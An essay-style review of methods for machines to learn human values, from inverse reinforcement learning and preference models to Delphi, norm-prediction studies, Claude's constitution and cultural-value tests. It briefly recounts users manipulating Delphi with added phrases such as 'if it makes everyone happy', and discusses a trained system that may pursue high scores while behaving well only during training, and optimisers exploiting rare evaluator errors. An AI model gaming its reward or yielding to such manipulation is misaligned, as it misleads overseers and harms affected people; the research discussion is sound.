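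A program could watch her for ten years and learn nothing more than that. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit her behaviour, and so do 100 and 99. So do 0 and 0, which would mean she doesn't care what she does. One way Ng and Russell chose among the candidates was to prefer rewards that make the chosen action beat the second-best by as much as possible, as Mario Martin explains in lecture notes on the method. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, this gives w = 1 and c = −1. The program would report that she detests the cinema, though nothing in her behaviour suggests it.

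Later researchers found better ways to choose a reward, but they did not remove the ambiguity. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) still treats the all-zero reward as a practical problem. To avoid it, the paper also gives the program examples of poor behaviour and looks for rewards that separate them from the good ones.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since adding 99 to both rewards would not change any decision. Some would disappear if the program could watch her in other circumstances, such as an evening when the widower was away. Inferring her rewards can also work better than copying her behaviour when circumstances change. A program that had copied her behaviour would keep going to the widower's old flat after he moved in with his daughter, while one that had learned she values his company would look for his new address.

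It could learn that only if the programmer had listed "with the widower" and "at the widower's flat" as different states. Her promise is even harder to include because it is a fact about the past. A programmer can include past events in the states, but first has to realise which ones matter.

Many successful applications did not depend on learning the correct reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) points out that some of the best-known methods aim to perform as well as the expert and produce a reward function only as a by-product. A program trained this way might drive well even if its reward function did not capture what the driver cares about.

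### Values and mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed that the person behaves optimally, but people don't. The usual fix was to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, so they often make small mistakes but rarely large ones. By 2022, a method built on this idea had become the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning (Gleave and Toyer, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

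Noise explains occasional slips but not repeated mistakes. If a man resolves every Monday to give up smoking and lights a cigarette every Tuesday, such a program would infer that he wants to smoke on Tuesdays. To do better, it has to infer both what he wants and how he turns wants into actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described a person as a reward function R paired with a *planner* p, which takes in a reward function and produces behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They asked whether any program could infer both R and p from behaviour. Even a program that already knew exactly what the person would do in every possible situation could not recover R.

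| Explanation | Reward for visiting | Reward for the cinema | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes visiting and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Visits |
| She dislikes visiting and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Visits |
| She wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Visits whatever the rewards are | Visits |

A planner that maximises R and a planner that minimises −R always choose the same action, because the option with the highest R also has the lowest −R. Observing her for longer cannot show which explanation is right, since both predict the same choice in every situation she could face. But they imply opposite ways of helping her. An assistant that accepted the top row of the table would offer her a lift to the widower's flat, and one that accepted the row below would try to keep her away from him.

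When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would generate it. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so a reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

The explanation from habit may be even simpler than the true one. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and this one contains little else. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were. If her behaviour took 1,000 bits to describe, the explanation from habit might take 1,010 and a sensible one 1,300. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they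 would pay for goods. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of those people's values and biases would have to include that difference.

They conjectured, but did not prove, that sensible explanations are always more complex. As evidence, they noted that cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that people change their minds about what is rational when someone argues with them. They also conceded that results about simplicity depend on the programming language, and that in a sufficiently contrived one the sensible explanation would be the shortest. But the problem of opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture. In any reasonable language, even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its counterpart with the opposite reward would be only slightly longer.

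The problem goes away if the program makes assumptions about people that observation alone cannot supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. If it assumes that people usually choose what is better for them by their own standards, it can reject the explanation that she always chooses badly. Other researchers had assumed a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred its strength together with the person's preferences. A program could also learn what mistakes people make in cases where their goals are already known, and assume that they make similar mistakes elsewhere.

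It might also help to examine a person's internal reasoning. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet with a hand that only four tens could beat. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, having concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. The action is the same in both cases, but the reasoning differs, so anyone who could read her reasoning could tell which she wanted, provided they knew what each part of it stood for. Working that out for a human brain would itself be a hard problem.

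Mild assumptions can rule out the idea that the neighbour visits a man because she can't stand him. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share them. Choosing assumptions is harder when reasonable people disagree about which actions were mistakes. One caseworker may think that the neighbour was being sentimental when she refused the flat across town, and would have been happier there. Another may think that she wanted most to keep her promise. Both agree about everything she did, so what the system infers about her interests depends on which caseworker its designers agree with, and making that choice requires authority as well as skill.

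In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) changed the person's role by describing a game in which a human and a robot both score points by the human's reward function, which only the human knows at the start. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. For instance, the neighbour might take the robot to meet the widower instead of waiting for it to notice him. Teaching should produce much better data than silent observation, but the robot would still need some assumption about how people teach to work out what the visit was meant to show.

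### Scores from choices

Companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models. In this method, people see two answers from a chatbot and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. By 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published work on language models trained this way.

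The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, the probability that someone picks A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

This is noisy rationality applied to a single choice. The probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

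Suppose 75 per cent of the choices favour A. Then 1 + exp(−(rA − rB)) equals 1/0.75, or 4/3, so exp(−(rA − rB)) is 1/3 and the gap rA − rB is ln 3, or about 1.10.

At least two kinds of population would produce this number. In one, everybody slightly favours A and would pick it three times out of four. In the other, three-quarters of people always pick A and a quarter firmly prefer B. The gap is 1.10 in both cases, although it doesn't describe anyone in the divided population. A chatbot that always gave answer A would be a mild compromise for the first population, but in the second it would always give a quarter of people the answer they didn't want.

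If the data consist of one anonymous choice per person between A and B, no method of analysis can tell these populations apart. The people who designed the data collection could have distinguished them by asking everyone twice, but they didn't. If each undecided person's two answers were independent, about 62.5 per cent of the undecided population would give the same answer both times, compared with everyone in the divided one.

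Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information *hidden context*. The term covers anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive, such as who is answering, their mood, and the instructions they were following. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme that helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for the majority but seriously harms students who can't afford college without it.

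A choice between two answers records which one a student prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 80 per cent of students are well off. Advice on essays is worth 1 to every student, while information about a grant is worth 0 to the well-off students and 10 to the rest. The grant information is worth 2 on average, twice as much as the essay advice. But 80 per cent of students prefer the essay advice, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

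Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this. Given enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a model that fits a single score to many people's choices ranks options by how often, on average, people prefer each one to the others. A company that trains such a model is therefore using a voting rule, the Borda count, whether or not it means to. The rule is subject to the paradoxes of voting and gives people an incentive to misreport what they want.

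To improve on this, they proposed having the model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. They tested the method on Anthropic data in which some raters had been asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the answer that better avoided assisting with harmful requests. The model had no information about which instructions each rater had received, but its estimates spread out where the two aims conflicted. When the researchers then had the system avoid answers with low worst-case scores, it was much less likely to favour answers that complied with *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. A wide spread of scores is a useful warning that something is missing, but somebody still has to find out whether the cause is students' incomes, raters' instructions or something else.

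### What a preference leaves out

Even with perfect data about people's preferences, a preference may be a poor stand-in for a value. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences fail to capture what people mean by their values, and that measuring utility on a single scale ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure. They also deny that a rational person has to maximise expected utility, a standard most of these methods take for granted.

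The choice between midwifery and cabinetmaking shows how this could go wrong. If someone finds the two careers on a par and picks each half the time when asked, the Bradley-Terry gap between them is zero. The gap is also zero for someone who has thought about two brands of salt and finds them equal. It correctly summarises what each person chose, but it doesn't show that the career choice calls for much more discussion.

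Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that the people affected have agreed on and that suit the AI system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. For the housing office, this would mean asking what a good allocation officer does, and not only what residents would pick from a menu. The proposal is attractive because people already hold doctors and judges to the standards of their roles. But a standard such as "treat applicants with respect" is itself a value that someone has to interpret, and the residents who disagree about need and waiting time may well disagree about what a good officer does.

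The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024) that robust alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. He treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, which can arise whenever one party acts on another's behalf. In the standard economic model, a principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that made even a selfish agent do as the principal wished. But two parties who want exactly the same thing can still fail if one lacks information the other has. For example, if one thinks of a number and both win a prize when the other guesses it, the guess will probably be wrong unless someone passes on the number.

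LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of communicating information, and that language does this better than anything else because people can combine words to be as specific as they like. He contrasts it with inverse reinforcement learning, which has to infer from people's actions what they could have said, and years of observation can still leave this unclear. Asking is also faster, which matters when the stakes are too high to wait for more examples or when people's values are changing.

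He is surely right that asking helps, but it is harder to establish that asking is necessary. His argument shows that complicated values need a rich channel of information, not that language is the only such channel. He says himself that his arguments at least support the weaker claim that language is highly valuable. The result about contracts also assumes that the principal can enforce them, which may not be possible with a very capable machine.

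Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to speech. Their program had a full description of what the person would do in every situation, which could include what she would say if asked. A woman who says she wants to stay near the widower might want to, or she might always say the opposite of what she wants. A listener has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This is one of the easiest assumptions to accept, though it is less safe when the answer affects who gets a flat.

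LaCroix saw little hope in the language models of 2024 because he thought they handled the form of language without its meaning. But he allowed that a merely functional understanding might be enough for some of the problems he described, and that a model which showed both real understanding and improved alignment would support his thesis. On that view, a machine's ability to use the neighbour's explanation correctly in new cases matters more than whether it understands the explanation in some deeper sense, and researchers can test that ability.

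Most of the limits in this line of research come from particular choices about data, and a company can choose to record who made each comparison, or ask how much it matters to them or why. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is different because it would hold for any machine, however powerful, that had only behaviour to go on and made no assumptions about people. But it also holds for people. The other residents of the neighbour's building have had only her words and actions to go on, and some of them know why she refused the flat. The result therefore doesn't prove that her values are permanently illegible to machines, since it would then prove the same about her friends.

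Her friends manage because they start with many assumptions about what people are like, and the result doesn't prevent a machine from starting with the same ones. Programmers had little success writing those assumptions down. But people reveal them whenever they excuse, blame or explain each other, and language models learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people had done so.

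## Language models that predict moral judgements, 2021 to 2026

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a passage, adjusting its internal numbers each time to make the correct word slightly more likely. They repeat this across a very large collection of books, websites and conversations. A model will continue the sentence "I never called her back, and now I feel" more accurately if it has learned that people tend to regret neglecting their friends.

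Text contains evidence about values that earlier programs lacked. A man who resolves every Monday to give up smoking might write on a forum that he is ashamed of Tuesday's cigarette. His sister might tell him to stop making excuses, and a stranger might reply that life is short. His shame shows that he considers the cigarette a mistake, and the replies show what other people think matters. People also write down exceptions. If a woman asks online whether she was wrong to turn down a flat across town, somebody will ask whether anyone was relying on her, so no programmer has to list promises as a relevant feature beforehand.

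Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to writing as much as to speech, but a model trained on text can learn the assumptions people make about each other. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith were right that moral judgements follow a learnable pattern, such a model is a good place to look for it.

Models' answers often resemble human opinion in surveys. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* reports one explanation, that models are a "distilled form of crowdsourcing" because so many people contributed to their training data. On this view, the more often people endorse a statement in the data, the more likely a model is to accept it. This would also predict some characteristic errors, since people write a lot about what surprises or annoys them and very little about what everybody does without comment.

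### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a program called Delphi online and invited the public to ask it moral questions. To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*) took a language model that already did well on common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, compiled from paid online workers. Delphi's answers reflected some changes of context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

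Delphi matched the workers' judgements on 92.8 per cent of situations held back from training, against 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would have to teach machines morality explicitly. They repeated this conclusion in a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), where GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent.

Two of the paper's own results suggest otherwise. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included examples. Those examples can hardly have taught it morality from scratch, so much of the gap probably came from a mismatch with the kind of answer the test required. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the examples, fewer than 2,000 judgements, so the underlying model seems to have already had most of what the task required.

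The public soon found flaws in Delphi's judgements. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, it rated drunk driving as wrong but "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one" as acceptable. It rated anything as acceptable, including genocide, when users added "if it makes everyone happy". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* records that Delphi accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but not $15 billion. Within days the site had a disclaimer, and visitors soon had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

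These failures are consistent with the model's score of 92.8 per cent. The test questions came from the same collection as the training data, while members of the public sent more than four million queries, and many of them were trying to make the model fail.

Jiang and colleagues based Delphi on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes correct those judgements. Delphi had no such correction, and the people who supplied its judgements were mostly educated white Americans. Its makers called it descriptive, meaning that it predicted what people think, not what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a model which generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. Delphi answered "it's wrong", when "most of the workers we paid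 would call this wrong" would have been more accurate. The more accurate wording would have helped, though people might still have treated the answers as authoritative.

### Guessing the average rating

Later general-purpose models did very well without special training on moral judgements. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 places to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating for every scenario, and averaged its answers.

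GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the human averages. They were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. Participants had to answer in whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded the estimates to match, GPT-4.5 was still closer to the averages than 553 participants. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each closer than at least 96 per cent of participants, even after rounding.

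This is strong evidence that models can predict a consensus, but the comparison with people favours the models, because participants gave their own opinions while the models had to predict the average. Suppose half of a group rates crying on a bus at 3 and the other half at 7. The average is 5, and everyone is 2 points away from it, even if they all know that opinion is divided. A model that answers 5 beats everyone in the group without having any information they lack. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is plausible for belching in church, where few people have a private view. They also acknowledge that a fair test would ask people to guess the average too.

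One of the largest errors was on reading in church, which people rated 6.43 on average, presumably thinking of hymns and scripture, while GPT-4.5 rated it 2.73. All four models rated kissing at the cinema much more acceptable than people did, perhaps because films and novels often show it but rarely mention its effect on people sitting nearby. They rated mumbling at the cinema less acceptable than people did, although it is the considerate way to talk there.

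Such errors tended to go in the same direction across models, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaging about 0.49. So a housing office could not get a reliable second opinion simply by buying a second model. If four models had errors of the same size and that average correlation, averaging their answers would reduce the typical error by about a fifth, compared with half if their errors were independent.

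In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) ran a harder version of this test with GPT-5 and three models from early 2026. The models estimated each society's average ratings in a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who had rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to 2.5. The table gives the share of people whose own ratings were further from their society's average than each model's estimates were.

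| Model | United States, 2025 study | Mean of 90 societies, 2026 study | Lowest and highest society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | not tested | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | not tested | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | not tested | |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 55% | 5% and 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 46% | 2% and 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 82% | 17% and 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 58% | 4% and 99% |

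GPT-5 appears in both studies, and the share of people it beat fell from 99 to 55 per cent. This is partly because the models predict some societies' judgements less accurately than others', and they were much worse still at predicting how societies differ. Calibration also contributed, because all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did and spread their ratings more widely. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the most people and GPT-5.4 the fewest, yet both models' estimates had the same average correlation, 0.83, with people's ratings within a society. They were equally good at predicting which behaviours people accept more than others, but Claude's estimates were closer to the actual ratings.

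Eriksson and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because the models ran with different reasoning settings. Most respondents were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. Even so, a correlation of 0.83 or more across everyday situations, averaged over 90 societies, is far beyond what a programmer could have achieved by writing rules. It is the best single piece of evidence that a large part of human values is already legible to machines, although it shows this only for average judgements.

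### Advice that people rate highly

Other researchers have compared models with people at giving advice or choosing what to do. *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* (Dolan, 2024), a PsyPost article, describes a study in which three chatbots took a situational judgement test, which describes an awkward social situation and offers several responses. The chatbots were better than human participants at picking the most effective responses, as judged by the test's answer key rather than by average opinion.

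In another study, people rated a model's moral reasoning above that of humans on almost every dimension, including virtue and trustworthiness. The education writer Stephen Downes cautions that the ratings were a side question, as the researchers mainly wanted to know whether people could tell which answers came from a machine. Strimling and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*.

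The word "perceived" in that title is important because readers who rate a paragraph of advice reward clear and considerate prose, which models write easily, and don't have to live with the result. If the widower's neighbour asked whether to take the flat across town, a stranger might prefer the model's reply to a friend's, even though the friend may know that she has been looking for an excuse to move. High ratings do show that models can give reasons that people recognise as good, which a system that worked from postcodes could not do.

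### What GPT-4 did to an old argument

By 2023, GPT-4 handled everyday moral questions well enough to prompt a dispute about older fears of AI. Matthew Barnett started it with the post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which discussed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), particularly Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Barnett says at the start that he is not claiming MIRI expected AI systems to fail to understand human values.

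His argument is about when people could access that understanding and how they could use it. In 2007, it seemed that only a superintelligent machine could produce a faithful account of what people value, and by then a mistake might be fatal. GPT-4 arrived long before superintelligence, and developers can use it much like any other program. They can describe an outcome, get a judgement of how good it is, and use that judgement to train another system. The owner of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump could have used GPT-4 to evaluate each possible rescue. It would have given a low rating to the one in which an explosion throws the mother's body into the air, without needing a rule about explosions.

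GPT-4 is a very large model, so its success is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that a complete list of human values would be long. Barnett did not claim that values had turned out to be simple. In the discussion of his post, he stressed that GPT-4's account of them was explicit and easy to use.

Yudkowsky, Soares and others replied that the fear had always been about what a system pursues rather than what it understands. A successful con artist, for example, understands what his victims care about. A system trained on GPT-4's judgements may pursue good outcomes, or it may pursue high scores and behave well for as long as good behaviour earns them. Both kinds of system could behave identically during training.

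Barnett accepts that this problem remains, so much of the dispute is about what people at MIRI meant in 2007. He seems right that specifying values well enough to give useful feedback has become much easier, but his critics are right that this does not make a machine care about those values.

They could still disagree about how good the judgements need to be. Suppose a model wrongly gives its highest rating to one plan in every thousand that it sees, and that these errors are independent. If a housing officer asks it about ten plans, the chance that any of them gets such a rating is

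1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. A powerful system that searches 10,000 plans for the highest rating will almost certainly come across at least one, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.99995, and it may well choose it. Delphi's visitors carried out a search of this kind by hand. So a model could be an excellent adviser and still be unsafe as the target of a very capable optimiser. How unsafe depends on whether better models make such errors rare enough, and on whether anyone checks the winning plan.

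### Principles written for a reader with judgement

AI companies now rely on this ability when they govern the models themselves. Anthropic published a set of instructions for its Claude models in May 2023, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude struggled to apply them to new situations, which is consistent with McDowell's view. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic replaced them with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which contrasts guiding a model by clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating its judgement. The new document relies mostly on judgement, although Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, notes that it keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec.

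Anthropic's constitution for Claude runs to 84 pages and is written mainly for Claude to read, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Much of it explains the reasons behind the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* describes how Claude writes practice conversations in which the constitution might matter, produces responses that fit it, and ranks possible responses. Anthropic can then train later models on the results.

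The method depends on the model having learned from other people's writing how to apply words like "honest" and "caring" to new cases, without needing them defined in neutral terms. This avoids the old problem of a rulebook that can never be finished, but the method also inherits the model's mistakes. If Claude consistently misreads a principle, its practice conversations and rankings will contain the misreading, and the next model will learn from them. People who review samples of the data could catch some of these errors, provided they read the principle differently from Claude.

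The approach also gives up some of the openness that Scott Alexander valued in explicit rules, because it is hard to check whether a model weighed honesty against kindness the way its constitution describes. A company also chose the principles. Hard constraints make sense where a single error would be disastrous and recognising the case takes little judgement.

### Law as a textbook

The legal scholar Jack Boeglin has proposed law as a source of values with a better claim to authority. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026), which the research group LawAI posted in August, argues that people have treated law as a way to penalise badly aligned systems and have neglected its use in teaching systems how to behave. Statutes and court decisions record centuries of work on how one party should act on behalf of another, and machines can learn from them because they are written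 down.

His example is a user who tells ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for 30 May 2027. The best-rated hotel with a vacancy wants $1,000, because the Indianapolis 500 is on that day. Boeglin divides the assistant's problem into four parts:

- Control means that the assistant takes on the user's aims and keeps to what the user has authorised.
- Orientation is the question of whom it works for. The law on agents would forbid it to choose a worse room because OpenAI earned a larger commission.
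- Divination is working out what the user wants. Courts have long interpreted vague instructions by looking at past dealings, common commercial practice and what would be reasonable.
- Ethics covers what it may not do for anyone, such as blackmailing the hotelier to get a lower price.

The proposal is attractive because case law contains detailed disputes with the arguments of both sides and an authoritative decision, which an argument on a forum lacks. Legislatures and courts also have a standing to settle conflicts that companies and crowds of paid workers lack.

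Boeglin anticipates the objections that law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and designed for humans. Incompleteness seems the most serious for the values discussed here. English housing law, for example, does not settle how to weigh nine years of waiting against greater need. English courts generally do not enforce a promise made for nothing in return, so the neighbour's promise to the widower would probably not be enforceable as a contract. Law is easy for a machine to read partly because legislators and judges wrote it for readers who don't know the people involved, and they left out much of what only those people would know.

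### Rewording, pressure and unfamiliar cases

Delphi changed its verdicts when users added a few words, so it matters whether newer models do the same. Eriksson and colleagues tested two changes to their prompt on 30 scenarios. In one, they asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was instead of asking the model to imagine a survey, and in the other, they used a scale from 0 to 100. Their main findings held for all four models under both changes. They had also accidentally left out a space, so their prompts contained phrases like "the appropriateness ofargue at a party". When they restored the space for a large subset of the scenarios, the correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings within a society changed by no more than 0.01.

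However, these changes were harmless and did not try to persuade the model, as even a bad argument like "because it hurts no-one" does. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* comes closer to testing that sort of influence. The researchers gave 21 models a total of 43,200 prompts in which one person either helps or refuses to help another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or a bad reputation. Every model except Llama 2 7B, which is small and old, agreed that helping a person of good standing is good and refusing is bad. In other cases the models differed enough to change how much cooperation the researchers would expect in a population. Prompts could also shift the models' judgements, particularly prompts that stated a goal.

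A council might welcome a model that responds to arguments, since it could tell the model to apply the council's own priorities. It would be less happy if applicants could also sway the model. People who already slant their answers on questionnaires would have another way to influence the decision. Caseworkers respond to arguments too, but an applicant could test far more versions of a letter on a model than on a caseworker.

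Models do worse when the answer is less likely to be common knowledge. Eriksson and colleagues had survey results from 26 societies for both the early 2000s and 2023–24. They asked models to estimate people's ratings now and twenty years earlier, then checked whether the estimates showed the right direction of change in the acceptability of each of 120 behaviours. GPT-5 got the direction right for 52 per cent of the behaviours, GPT-5.4 for 46 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 for 50 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 65 per cent. Only Gemini did better than always answering "more acceptable", which would have been right for 56 per cent. This is a poor result for systems that might advise people while norms are changing, although some of the measured change may not be real because the two surveys had different respondents.

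Most tests also supply the relevant facts. Aarhus University's *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* notes that researchers typically use multiple-choice questions or ask models whether they agree with prepared statements. It proposes comparing free-form answers to dilemmas instead. *Where Norms and References Collide* tests whether a model can use unstated norms to work out what someone is referring to in everyday physical tasks such as cleaning and tidying. For example, a guest who asks a robot for "the glass" presumably wants a clean one, not the one with lipstick on it.

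Whoever writes the prompt "refusing a flat because of a promise to a neighbour" has already picked out the fact that matters, which is the part of kindness that McDowell compared to perception. In a forty-page housing file, the promise might be half a sentence in a caseworker's note about something else. A model might judge the case perfectly if asked about the promise, yet never bring it up otherwise. To test this, the housing office would have to give the model complete files and check whether it picked out what experienced caseworkers noticed. Picking out those facts is a different skill from estimating how Americans feel about an act that has already been described.

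## Tests on local customs and personal relationships, 2023 to 2026

Language models can predict a society's average judgement of everyday behaviour better than many of its members can. The housing office rarely needs that average, because it serves one town and decides about one applicant at a time, and a decision can depend on the applicant's obligations to a neighbour.

### An average that suits nobody

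Suppose the town has two wards of equal size. People in the harbour ward have lived beside their relatives for generations, while most people in the hill ward are newcomers with small children. The office asks residents to rate three kinds of offer from 0 to 10. For simplicity, everyone in a ward gives the same answers.

| Offer | Harbour ward | Hill ward | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flat in the same street | 9 | 1 | 5 |
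| Large flat across town | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Medium flat halfway between | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A model that answered 5, 5 and 6 would have predicted the town's average answers perfectly. If the office relied on that model, it would offer everyone a flat halfway across town, which is nobody's first choice. The office makes a separate offer to each household, so it doesn't need to compromise between the wards. An average can be a sensible guide when everyone has to live with the same decision, such as where to put a bus stop.

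Real residents would also disagree within each ward. If a model gives a single answer *m* for everybody, its average squared error is

(m − μ)² + B + W

where μ is the town's average, B is the variance between the wards' averages, and W is the variance among people in the same ward. For the small flat, B is 16, because each ward's average is 4 points from the town's. Suppose W is 1. A perfect estimate of the town's average makes the first term zero and still leaves an error of 17. A model that knew each person's ward could reduce the error to 1, and to do better it would have to know something about the person. A better estimate of the average does nothing to reduce B or W.

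### From one country to the next

The same problem arises between countries, since the models in Eriksson and colleagues' 2026 test were much worse at predicting how societies differ than at predicting judgements within one. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a more extreme case when it compared models' descriptions of countries with survey data on six dimensions of culture. The models gave all the countries similar profiles, close to the middle of nearly every scale, while the real profiles differed markedly. This makes accuracy hard to interpret. A model that gave every country 50 out of 100 for individualism would be only 2 points out for a country that scored 52 and 40 points out for one that scored 90, though it used no information about either. The paper therefore also measures how far a model's answers for each country differ from the global average.

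Better data about who prefers what should help. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations, collected in late 2023, between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described their values and wrote instructions for an ideal AI. They then held conversations, some about their values or a local controversy. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

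PRISM linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. These profiles supply some of what Siththaranjan and colleagues called hidden context, which anonymous comparisons lack. Participants mostly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether value alignment was important, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. The qualities that people called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. Kirk and colleagues warn that the design of the task may explain some of this, but the weak relationship suggests that a general statement of someone's values is a poor guide to how they judge a particular case.

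The dataset improved on anonymous ratings from a few paid workers, but it is still coarse. Everyone took part in English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. The British and American samples had at least 300 people each, which leaves an average of about a dozen for each of the other countries. That is too few to distinguish between districts of the same city.

### Measures that move when the question does

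Researchers often measure a model's cultural values by giving it a survey written for people. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested whether the results are stable. They asked five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. Then they reversed the order of the options, or asked the models to answer with an option's number instead of its text.

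On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. These trivial changes of format often moved a model's answers by more than that. A researcher who found that a model "leans American" might therefore have reached a different conclusion by reversing the order of the options. People's survey answers also shift with format, and the study doesn't compare the models' shifts with people's. Even so, a measure that shifts this much cannot support fine distinctions between cultures.

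The team also asked models to answer as people from a given country would. On average, the gap between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.14 times the gap between human answers from different countries. An automated search for better prompts, which included examples of real answers, reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, the answers of people in another country were on average a better guide to what people in a given country thought than the models' answers were.

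In 2026, Eriksson and colleagues found that their results were much more stable when they changed their prompts. Their models were newer, and they asked for estimates of how people rate everyday conduct, which may be an easier task than reproducing opinions on public questions. The 2025 failures may not apply to current models, which would need to be given the same test. Success at estimating how people rate crying on a bus also doesn't show that models can reproduce opinions on immigration or religion.

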